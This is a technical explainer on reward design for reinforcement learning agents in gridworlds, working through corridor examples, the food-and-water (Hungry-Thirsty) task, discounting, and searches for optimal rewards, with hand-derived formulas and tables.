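# Reward design in gridworlds with several needs or ordered subgoals, and the optimal policies that result

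## Gridworlds, rewards and optimal policies

A gridworld is a small board of cells on which a simulated agent moves one cell at a time and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour from rewards, like gridworlds because they can compute the best possible behaviour exactly and compare it with what the agent does. Reward design means choosing the rewards. This is easy when the board has one goal cell, because the designer can reward the agent for reaching it. It is harder when the agent has several needs, such as food and water, or has to do things in order, such as fetching coffee before walking to an office. A small change to one reward can then change which behaviour is best, and two very different sets of rewards can lead to the same best behaviour.

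Gridworlds are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, which in the simplest case are just the cells, and a set of actions, such as a step north, south, east or west. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for each state and action. For example, a step east might always succeed, or might fail one time in ten because the floor is slippery. A reward function assigns numerical rewards, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, draws a cell with three open neighbours that the agent enters with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. These probabilities are the same whichever route the agent took to the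 cell.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Following it produces a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In one of Santana's examples, a rabbit on a two-by-two board steps onto an empty cell (reward 0), then a carrot (+10), then a hazard (−100). With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × (−100) = −72. Without the last step, it would be 9.

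Discounting keeps the return finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Discounting also favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the next step.

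The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. There may be several optimal policies, and they all have the same values. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, so one can draw it as an arrow in every cell.

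### A corridor of five cells

Write V(s) for the value of state s under an optimal policy. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The quantity in brackets is the action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The value of a state is the highest Q of any action available there, and an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state.

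Murphy applies the equation to a corridor of three ordinary cells, here numbered 1 to 3, with a dead end beyond cell 1 and a goal beyond cell 3. The run stops when the agent enters the dead end or the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, V(3) = 1 because the agent can step from cell 3 into the goal. From cell 2 its best action is to move to cell 3, so V(2) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and likewise V(1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stepping back from cell 3 to cell 2 delays the reward by two steps, so that action has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is less than the value of 1 for entering the goal. The table gives the value of each action for three discount factors.

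| Cell and action | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, back (into the dead end) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, forward | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2, back | 0 | 0.729 | 1 |
| 2, forward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3, back | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3, forward (into the goal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Murphy's text puts every action value at 1 when γ = 1. That overlooks the step into the dead end, which ends the run with nothing.)

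Only the middle column has a single best move in every cell. At γ = 0 only the next step's reward counts, so both moves have value 0 in cells 1 and 2. At γ = 1 delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so an agent that breaks ties badly can move between cells 1 and 2 for ever, always choosing a move of value 1 but never collecting a reward. The rewards are identical in all three columns, so the optimal policy depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards.

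### Why a reward is not a grade

The agent maximises the return, so it matters how often it can collect a reward as well as how large the reward is. People overlook this when they read a reward as a rating of the agent's current state. Santana's description of the reward as indicating the "goodness" of states and actions invites this reading, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found it behind many of the faulty rewards that experienced practitioners wrote.

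Now suppose the agent can also wait in cell 1 of the corridor, with a reward of 0.1 per step. Waiting forever has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while walking from cell 1 to the goal has a return of 0.81. The optimal policy in cell 1 is therefore to wait forever, even though the reward for reaching the goal is ten times the reward for one step of waiting. The same is true for any waiting reward above 0.081. This threshold is lower for a more far-sighted agent. At γ = 0.99, it falls to about 0.0098, because walking has a return of 0.98 and waiting forever has a return of 100 times the per-step reward.

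### The task metric and the reward

The designer of the corridor presumably wanted the agent to reach the goal. That is the task metric, the designer's own measure of success, and it need not match the reward the agent receives. Booth and colleagues define the metric as a function that gives a score to a whole run, whereas a reward function assigns a number to each step. Sometimes a metric can be translated directly into a reward. In the food-and-water grid they study, the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and a reward of 1 for each such step reproduces it. They point out that not every metric can be rewritten as a reward on single steps.

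A sparse reward is given only when the agent succeeds as the task metric defines success. It doesn't favor any particular way of doing the task, but a learner may wander for a long time before it receives anything to learn from. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives the example of a grid in which the agent has just enough time, 13 steps, to reach the goal without a detour. If the agent explores by making occasional random moves, the number of samples it needs grows like the number of actions raised to the power 13, which is about 67 million for four actions. Small "breadcrumb" rewards along the route make learning much easier, because the difficulty then depends on a much shorter stretch than the full 13 steps.

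Rewards given along the way to a goal are called dense. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses "reward design" in the narrow sense to mean replacing a sparse reward with a denser one. The denser reward can lead the agent away from the goal. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The corridor with the waiting reward is a smaller example of the same problem.

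A reward encodes the task if its optimal policy also does best on the task metric. To test this, Booth and colleagues compute one optimal policy for the sparse reward, which is their reference, and another for the reward under examination, and check that the two reach the same score. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, use a stricter notion. They fix a target policy in advance and call a reward "correct" if its optimal policy is that one. If a different route scores as well as the target policy's route, a reward that favours it would encode the task without being correct.

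Whether a reward encodes the task also depends on the discount factor and the length of the corridor. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.05 for each step it waits in cell 1. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.5 and walking to the goal is worth 0.81, so the reward encodes the task of reaching the goal. At γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 5, which is more than walking, so the reward no longer encodes that task. A longer corridor can have the same effect at γ = 0.9. Walking is still worth 0.53 if the goal is seven steps from the waiting cell, but at eight steps it is worth 0.48 and the agent stays where it is, a failure that a test in the short corridor would not reveal.

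### Needs, subgoals and what the state must record

A subgoal is a condition that the agent must meet before it can meet the final one. Some subgoals, such as picking up coffee on the way to the office, have to be met only once. Others may have to be met again. In the food-and-water grid, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so quenching thirst is a subgoal of eating, but the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on every step. Thirst is therefore a need, which is a condition that returns after the agent has satisfied it.

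The distinction affects how much reward the agent can accumulate. A bonus of 0.1 for picking up the coffee, if the agent can collect it only once, adds at most 0.1 to the return. But if the agent gets 0.1 for each step on which it is not thirsty, it can keep collecting that reward as long as it stays near the water. At γ = 0.9, collecting it on every step adds 1 to the return, ten times the single bonus.

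Both cases require more of the state than a position. Imagine an agent halfway between the water and the food. If it is thirsty it should turn towards the water, and if it is not, towards the food. A policy that sees only the cell has to give the same instruction in both cases. (It could toss a coin, which is hardly better.)

Leaving thirst out of the state also breaks the Markov property. When the agent tries to eat at the food, the probability that it is still free of thirst is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 five steps after its last drink, but only 0.21 after fifteen steps. The chance that eating succeeds thus depends on the agent's past, which can't be determined from its position. Booth and colleagues therefore describe a state by the agent's location and two yes-or-no variables, one for hunger and one for thirst. A four-by-four grid then has 16 × 4 = 64 states.

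When a task has steps in a fixed order, the state also needs an entry for progress. Entering the office should earn a reward only when the agent is carrying coffee, and a reward function defined on cells alone cannot make that distinction. Each yes-or-no entry doubles the number of states, so ten of them turn 16 cells into 16,384 states. Murphy notes that exact calculation often becomes intractable when the state combines many separate quantities, which is one reason the worked examples in this field are so small.

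### Computing the optimal policy, and learning it

Value iteration computes an optimal policy from the transition probabilities and rewards, without the agent having to move. It starts from a guess for the value of every state, usually 0. Each sweep puts the current guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new ones. In the original corridor at γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives cell 3 the value 1 and leaves the others at 0. The second sweep gives cell 2 the value 0.9, the third gives cell 1 the value 0.81, and after that nothing changes. The largest error in any cell goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 to 0. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the guesses always converge to the true values when γ is below 1.

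Q-learning does without the rules. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate η sets how far each correction moves an estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Suppose η = 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to walk straight from cell 1 to the goal. After this first run, the last step has an estimate of 0.5 and all other estimates are still 0. A second such run raises the last step to 0.75 and gives the forward step from cell 2 an estimate of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The forward step from cell 1 stays at 0 until a third run raises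 it to about 0.10. Sparse rewards are slow to learn from because every correction is zero until the agent first reaches the goal by chance.

Value iteration shows which behaviour a reward makes optimal, and so whether the reward encodes the task. Q-learning shows how easily an agent learns that behaviour from experience. Booth and colleagues use both methods because a reward can encode the task and still be hard to learn from. The total reward an agent collects is a poor measure of learning, since doubling every reward doubles the total without changing the optimal policy. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman instead count the steps on which the learner's preferred action agrees with the target policy, while Booth and colleagues sum the task metric over the whole of training.

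## Food and water: which behaviour each reward makes optimal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the food-and-water grid, called Hungry-Thirsty, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. The grid is six cells by six, and barriers with gaps divide it into four rooms. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's whole life. Booth and colleagues kept these rules but split the agent's life into runs of 200 steps, and they also used a four-by-four grid.

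The agent can move in any of four directions, eat, or drink. A move into a wall fails. Drinking works only at the water, where it removes thirst. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. Eating leaves the agent sated (not hungry) for one step, so it must eat again to stay sated. An agent that is not thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is sated.

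There are twelve ways to put food in one corner and water in another, and the walls make some of the walks much longer than others. Booth and colleagues give distances of 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest on the small board, and 5 and 16 on the large one. (They describe the hardest layout as opposite corners. Any route between opposite corners of a four-by-four board has an even number of moves, so the 9 must be slightly off or must belong to another pair of corners. The calculations below use 9, and 8 or 10 would give much the same results.)

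### The reward vector and two policies

In both papers the reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Four numbers therefore define it, written as a reward vector [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

In this notation the sparse reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. To encourage drinking, a designer can raise b above a. The reward doesn't depend on location, so the designer can't reward the agent for getting closer to the food.

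Singh and colleagues use two maps of arrows to show the policy that one of their agents learned. The arrows lead to the water when the agent is thirsty, and to the food when it is hungry but not thirsty. Under this shuttling policy, the agent drinks, walks along the connecting corridor to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns round at once, because it can't eat while thirsty.

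Singh and colleagues also found rewards under which the agent was free of thirst far more often but ate too little, because being free of thirst was so rewarding in itself. In the extreme case, the agent follows the water-only policy, in which it stays at the water, keeps drinking and never eats. It is then hungry but not thirsty, and earns b, on every step.

For most sensible rewards, the choice is between these two policies. The chance of becoming thirsty is the same on every step, however long ago the agent drank. An agent that is still not thirsty after a meal therefore has the same prospects as before it, so if that meal was worth getting, the next one is too. Waiting between the water and the food is no better than waiting at the water, where the agent can always drink. The only remaining decision is whether an agent that has just drunk should set out for the food or stay at the water.

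### Counting the steps of one round trip

The average reward of each policy below is calculated by hand from the rules and does not come from either paper. The calculation counts each step by the agent's condition at the end of that step. It assumes that moves succeed unless a wall is in the way, and that a drink always leaves the agent free of thirst, so an agent that drinks constantly stays that way. It also assumes that if the agent becomes thirsty on the same step as it eats, that meal still counts and only the next one fails.

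A round trip begins with the drink and ends just before the next drink. With the food three steps away, there are four ways it can go:

| When thirst strikes | Probability | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the first move | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On the second move | 0.09 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| On the third move | 0.081 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| At the food | 0.729 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 9 on average |
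| Average | | 2.98 | 3.44 | 0.73 | 6.56 |

In the second row, the agent drinks and makes one safe move, so it spends two steps hungry but not thirsty. On the next move it becomes thirsty, and it walks two cells back to the water, so it spends three steps both hungry and thirsty. The average trip lasts 13.71 steps.

For a general distance, let k be the number of moves from the water to the food, and let x = 0.9^k be the chance of getting there without becoming thirsty. The agent is hungry only after the drink and after each outward move that it completes without thirst. The chance of completing i such moves is 0.9^i, so the average number of hungry-only steps is

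1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^k = 10 − 9x.

The agent makes its i-th outward move only if it did not become thirsty on the previous i − 1 moves, so on average it makes 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(k−1) = 10(1 − x) outward moves, where x = 0.9^k. It makes the same number on the way back, and it is hungry and thirsty on all of them. With probability 1 − x, it becomes thirsty during the outward walk, and the move on which this happens also counts as hungry and thirsty. The average number of hungry and thirsty moves is therefore 11(1 − x).

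The agent reaches the food in time to eat with probability x. If it does, each meal has a 0.1 chance of being the last, so it eats ten times on average. The last meal leaves it sated but thirsty, and the others leave it neither hungry nor thirsty, so an average trip includes x steps of being only thirsty and 9x steps of being neither. The four counts add up to an average trip length of 21 − 10x steps.

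### When shuttling wins

The long-run average reward of the shuttling policy is the reward of an average trip divided by its length:

[ 11(1 − x)a + (10 − 9x)b + xc + 9xd ] / (21 − 10x)

The water-only policy earns b per step. Shuttling is better if its average is above b. Multiplying both sides by the length of the trip and cancelling the hungry-only steps, on which both policies earn b anyway, gives

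11(1 − x)a + xc + 9xd > (11 − x)b.

The left side is the reward the agent earns on the steps of the trip when it is thirsty, sated or both. The right side is the reward it would have earned by spending those 11 − x steps at the water.

Under the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] the inequality becomes 10x > 0, so shuttling is better at any distance. The agent eats less as the distance grows. It is sated on 10x of every 21 − 10x steps, which is about 53% of the time at k = 3 and 23% at k = 9. Most of the loss comes from failed trips. At k = 9, only 39% of trips reach the food before the agent gets thirsty.

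If the designer adds a reward for not being thirsty, so that the vector is [0, b, 1, 1], shuttling is optimal as long as b is below 10x/(11 − x). The table lists this limit for the four distances that Booth and colleagues report.

| Moves from water to food (k) | Chance of arriving without thirst (x) | Average length of a trip | Share of steps sated | Largest safe b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 13.7 | 53% | 0.71 |
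| 5 | 0.590 | 15.1 | 39% | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 17.1 | 23% | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 19.1 | 10% | 0.17 |

The vector [0, 0.5, 1, 1] therefore encodes the task at k = 3 but not at k = 9. Staying at the water averages 0.5 per step, while shuttling averages 0.66 at k = 3 and 0.42 at k = 9, so at k = 9 the agent does better to stay and drink. The optimal behaviour changes between k = 6, where the limit on b is 0.51, and k = 7, where it is 0.45. As with the waiting reward in the corridor, testing only at the short distance would miss the failure. Giving the agent a bonus for drinking and taking it back when thirst returns avoids the problem, provided the size of the bonus accounts for the discount factor.

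We can check the inequality against a reward submitted by a participant in Booth and colleagues' study. For [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], the left side is 6.78 and the right side 5.14 at k = 3, so shuttling should be optimal. At k = 9, the left side is 3.34 and the right side 5.31, so the agent should stay at the water. Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policies by value iteration and got the same result. The reward is valid when food and water are near each other, but when they are as far apart as possible, the agent remains hungry and not thirsty.

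### Penalties for being hungry

Reward vectors can also fail without any positive reward for drinking. For example, [−1, 0, 1, 1] punishes the agent only when it is both hungry and thirsty. With b = 0, the right side of the inequality is zero. The left side is 4.31 at k = 3, so the agent shuttles. At k = 9, the left side is −2.86, because an average trip has 6.74 steps of being hungry and thirsty but only 3.87 sated steps. The agent therefore avoids the penalty by staying at the water, where its reward is zero.

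The vector [0, −1, 1, 1] moves the penalty to the steps on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. This might appeal to a designer who thinks that an agent that is able to eat should hurry up and do so. It brings in a third policy, which is never to drink. Once such an agent is thirsty it stays hungry and thirsty, and earns a on every step. Comparing the average of the shuttling policy with a instead of b shows that shuttling beats never drinking if

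(10 − 9x)b + xc + 9xd > (10 + x)a.

With a = 0 the right side is again zero. The left side is 3.85 at k = 3 and −2.64 at k = 9. In the far layout the agent should stay thirsty, because each drink would start a walk on which it loses 1 per step and usually returns without having eaten.

Penalising only one of the two hungry conditions can make the agent stay at the water forever or never drink, depending on which condition is penalised. The reward [−1, −1, 1, 1] penalises both equally, and it makes shuttling between food and water optimal whatever the distance between them.

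Booth and colleagues rightly exclude every vector in which b is at least as large as both c and d, because none of these vectors gives the agent a reason to eat. Their stated reason is that the optimal policy is then to go to the water and keep drinking. That follows if a is no larger than b, but under [1, 0, 0, 0] the agent earns most by never drinking.

### Adding a constant or multiplying

The vector [−1, −1, 1, 1] is harmless because it is the sparse reward in another form: double [0, 0, 1, 1] and subtract 1 from each number. In the inequality for shuttling against staying at the water, the coefficients on the left add up to 11(1 − x) + x + 9x = 11 − x, which is also the coefficient on the right. Adding a constant m to all four rewards therefore adds (11 − x)m to both sides. Multiplying all four by a positive number multiplies both sides by it. Neither operation changes which side is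 larger, and the same holds for the comparison with never drinking. (Multiplying by a negative number would reverse both.)

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that in any task whose runs never end, changing every reward r to αr + β, with α positive, preserves the ranking of policies. A return of G becomes αG + β/(1 − γ), and the added term is the same for every policy. They also trained agents on the four-by-four board with [0, 0, 10, 10] and [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10], both of which are versions of the sparse reward. The agents ended up averaging 49.7 and 51.8 sated steps in 200, but results varied widely between agents, so the gap means little.

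Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in Hungry-Thirsty, because a run lasts 200 steps whatever the agent does. It can change the optimal policy in the corridor of five cells, where the run stops when the agent reaches the goal. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.2 to every reward makes entering the goal worth 1.2, while walking back and forth forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so an optimal agent would never enter the goal.

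### The order of events within a step

The written rules leave open some details that affect the numbers, such as whether the agent can become thirsty while drinking. Booth and colleagues told participants that an agent without thirst becomes thirsty with 10% probability on each successive step, which could include steps on which it drinks. If it does, a water-only agent would be thirsty after one step in eleven on average, because spells without thirst average ten steps and the next drink ends the thirst. It would earn (10b + a)/11 per step instead of b. With a = 0 and c = d = 1, the largest safe b rises to 110x/(100 − x), which is 0.81 at k = 3 and 0.43 at k = 9.

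A result from Muslimani and colleagues suggests that thirst striking on the same step as a meal spoils that meal, at least in their version. They put food and water in adjacent corners, three moves apart, and computed by value iteration that the optimal policy is sated on about 96 of 200 steps. The count above predicts 53% of 200, or 106. Starting the run at the water accounts for only a step or two of the difference. If thirst comes first and spoils the meal, the agent gets nine meals from each successful trip instead of ten. It is then sated for 9x of every 21 − 10x steps, or 96 steps in 200. This explanation is an inference from the close match with their score.

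If thirst cancels the effect of a meal, the agent is never sated and thirsty at once, so c no longer matters. The step that counted as thirsty but not hungry now counts as both. For [0, b, 1, 1], the largest safe b falls to 9x/(11 − x), which is 0.64 at k = 3 and 0.33 at k = 9.

| Rule | Largest safe b at k = 3 | Largest safe b at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking keeps thirst away, and the last meal counts | 0.71 | 0.37 |
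| Thirst can strike while drinking | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Thirst spoils the last meal | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Under each of these rules, [0, 0.5, 1, 1] passes in the near layout and fails in the far one.

### What discounting changes

A long-run average gives a meal the same weight whenever it comes, but discounting favours the water-only policy, because that policy earns b immediately while the food is always some steps away.

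*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) has a simpler gridworld with the same effect.

The board in that paper has two exits, with rewards of 2 and 20, and every step that doesn't reach an exit gives −2. With a small discount factor, the optimal policy goes to the nearest exit regardless of its reward, and with a large one it goes to the exit with the reward of 20 regardless of distance. Suppose the agent is one step from the small exit and five from the large one. Going to the small exit gives a return of 2 at any discount factor, while going to the large one gives −2.5 at γ = 0.5 and 6.2 at γ = 0.9.

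In Hungry-Thirsty with the reward vector [0, 0.1, 1, 1] and k = 9, shuttling is better on the average-reward test, earning 0.26 per step against 0.1 for staying at the water. If γ = 0.5 and the agent starts at the water just after a drink, staying there has a discounted value of 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

The value of setting out has three parts. On the way to the food the agent earns 0.1 for each step on which it is still free of thirst, and these rewards are worth

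0.1 × (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9² + … + 0.5⁸ × 0.9⁹) = 0.1635.

The agent reaches the food with probability 0.387, and nine steps of delay divide the value of its meals by 2⁹ = 512. A spell of eating is worth 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1.82 when it begins, so its value seen from the water is 0.387 × 1.82/512 = 0.0014. Whatever the agent earns after returning to the water adds about 0.006. The total is 0.171, which is less than 0.2, so the optimal policy at the water is to stay there. (An agent that starts next to the food and isn't thirsty will eat first. Once thirst has driven it to the water, it never leaves.)

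The same calculation for other discount factors gives the largest safe b for vectors of the form [0, b, 1, 1]:

| Discount factor | Largest safe b at k = 3 | Largest safe b at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.005 |

At γ = 0.99, which Booth and colleagues use for their reference policy, the average-reward test is almost exact. It becomes unreliable when the walk is long compared with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 but only two at γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.5 and the food nine moves away, almost any reward for not being thirsty keeps the agent at the water.

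### Optimal but not learned

The inequality shows which policy is optimal, but a learning agent may not find it. For [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], shuttling is optimal in both layouts because the left side is larger than the right (7.14 against 2.05 at k = 3, and 3.54 against 2.12 at k = 9). Muslimani and colleagues trained agents with this reward for 10,000 runs each, using Q-learning and two closely related algorithms with a range of settings. These agents were sated on an average of 1.6 steps in 200, compared with 49.7 for agents trained with [0, 0, 10, 10].

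A likely reason is that a learner that finds the water can earn 0.2 on almost every step from then on. To discover that the food is better, it has to reach the food by chance while it is not thirsty. Until it has done so a few times, it estimates that staying at the water is better. When b = 0, staying at the water does not earn this reward.

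## Searching for the reward that makes the agent eat most

Singh and colleagues built the food-and-water grid to judge rewards by how much a learner eats over its whole life, including the time it spends learning, rather than by which policy they make optimal. They modeled this on evolution: animals are born with their rewards, and evolution keeps the ones that lead to offspring, even if what they reward is only indirectly connected with reproduction.

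### The optimal reward problem

To state the problem, fix a learner A, meaning its algorithm and starting estimates, a set R of rewards it could use, and a probability distribution P over environments. To try out a reward r, draw an environment E from P and let the learner live in it, learning from r the whole time. The record of that life is a history h, and a fitness function F gives it a score. Chance affects both the environment and the life, so the score of r is an average over many lives. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average:

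r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼_E∼P 𝔼_h∼⟨A(r), E⟩ [F(h)]

The inner average is over the lives that learner A might have in environment E when it learns from r, and the outer average is over environments. The task metric F scores each life but plays no part in the learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls the reward that evaluates the agent the designer reward and the one that guides it the agent reward. In ordinary practice, the same reward is used for both.

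If R contains a reward function that rewards the agent directly for fitness, the optimal reward function can't do worse than that one. A search will therefore nearly always find one at least as good, so the important results are the size of the gain and the form of the best reward function.

The environments in the food-and-water grid are its twelve layouts. The water's location varies between layouts, so the learner has to discover it in each life. The learner needs to drink before eating in every layout, so a reward can have that need built in.

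### The best of 3,240 vectors

Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward vectors with entries between −1 and 1. The agent lived for 75,000 steps on the six-by-six board, learning by Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and occasionally moving at random. For each vector, they tried several learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best average, so that no vector ranked low only because a particular setting suited it badly.

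The best reward was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while it is thirsty and only 0.01 when it isn't. Singh and colleagues call the difference, 0.04, the thirst penalty. Their plot of the best fitness achieved at each penalty size has a narrow peak at 0.04.

They compared the winning reward with fitness-only rewards, which assign one value to being sated and another to being hungry, and ignore thirst. Many reward vectors beat the best fitness-only reward, and all of these vectors penalised thirst.

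The winning vector passes the test for shuttling from the previous section. With food and water 16 moves apart, the chance x of reaching the food without becoming thirsty is 0.185, and the left side of the inequality is

11 × 0.815 × (−0.05) + 0.185 × 1.0 + 9 × 0.185 × 0.5 = 0.57.

The right side is 10.815 × (−0.01) = −0.11, so shuttling beats staying at the water. At five moves the margin is wider, 3.02 against −0.10. Shuttling also beats never drinking at both distances.

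Oddly, the winning reward gives twice as much for being sated and thirsty as for being sated and not thirsty. This probably means little, because on an average round trip the agent is sated and thirsty for only a ninth as many steps as it is sated and not thirsty, and for none if thirst prevents the last meal from sating it.

### The same optimal policy, learned faster

The sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] also makes shuttling optimal at every distance, so the inequality can't explain why the winner did better. Singh and colleagues found that fitness-only rewards with a value of 0 for hunger did very badly, while the best fitness-only reward could use a negative value. These rewards differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant, so they have the same optimal policies, and the difference in performance must arise during learning.

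Singh and colleagues attribute this to the starting estimates, which they drew at random between −0.001 and 0.001. If the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate for an action falls from about 0 to about −0.025 when a hungry and thirsty agent first tries it under the winning vector. Every untried action in that state now has a higher estimate, so the agent tries one of those on its next visit. Negative rewards thus make the agent explore systematically. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], all estimates stay within 0.001 of zero until the first meal, and the agent's preferred moves depend on the random starting values.

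This also suggests why the thirst penalty should be small and why b should stay below zero. Staying thirsty forever at −0.05 per step gives a return of −5, while staying at the water at −0.01 per step gives −1, so drinking improves the agent's return even before it has ever eaten. But −1 is below the starting estimate of an untried action, so the agent keeps exploring after it has found the water. Muslimani and colleagues' agents hardly ate under [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], where staying at the water gives a return of 20, far above that estimate.

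### Boxes that must be opened

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes, again in corners of the board. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The box then opens fully and the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step. The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of both boxes, and the search covered 54,000 rewards.

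In one condition, called constant, a life lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, called step, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. The agent could not gain fitness in that half whatever its reward, so a good reward had to lead it to learn something it could use later.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the winning rewards in full:

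| Agent | Boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sated | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sated | One open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | One open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The best fitness-only rewards were 0.7 when sated and −0.005 when hungry in the constant condition, and 0.5 and −0.01 in the step condition. The best rewards overall also rewarded the agent for opening a box. In the step condition, the penalty was 0.04 smaller in the half-open state than in the other hungry states, which was enough for the agent to learn to reach and open the boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared at step 10,000, the agent immediately ate at nearly its full rate. An agent with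 the best fitness-only reward still had to learn at that point that boxes lead to food.

The winning reward made the agent run between the two boxes, while the fitness-only agent mostly waited beside one of them. Singh and colleagues say running is better in most layouts. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, disagree. They calculate a probability of 0.684 that the current box closes before the agent could reach the other one, and conclude that waiting is optimal. (The formula and distances they print actually give 0.573.)

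The best policy is the one that yields the most meals per step, which that probability alone doesn't determine. Opening and eating take two steps, and a box stays open for ten steps on average, so an agent that waits gets a meal every 12 steps. An agent that moves between boxes has to walk to the other box, sometimes wait for it to close, and then take two steps to open it and eat. If every move succeeds, this comes to about 9.5 steps per meal when the boxes are five moves apart, 10.7 at seven, 12.9 at ten and 17.3 at fifteen. Moving between boxes is therefore better than waiting only when they are five or seven moves apart, which is the case in half the layouts by Dabney and Barto's distances.

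### Agents with limits

The sparse reward would be good enough if the agent had unlimited time, the world never changed, and the learning method were sure to converge. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue more generally that a reward other than the designer's own helps because the agent is limited in some way, and that which reward helps depends on the limit.

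One experiment varies how far ahead an agent can plan. The board is a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, joined on the left. A worm sits at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The agent sees the worm and learns the effects of its moves, but it plans only d steps ahead. In the worst case, it has to look eight steps ahead for its plan to include the reward for eating. If d is too small, every action has the same value and the agent moves at random.

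Sorg and colleagues added a reward for taking an action the agent hasn't taken recently in its current state. If the agent last took that action there c steps ago, the extra reward is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0 for an action repeated at once, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. They ran a separate search at each planning depth for the best weights on eating and recency.

At every planning depth, the combined reward did at least as well as the reward based only on eating. The two did equally well at depth 0, where the agent ignores rewards, and from depth 8 on, where planning for worms is already optimal. In between, the combined reward did much better, at some depths improving results as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

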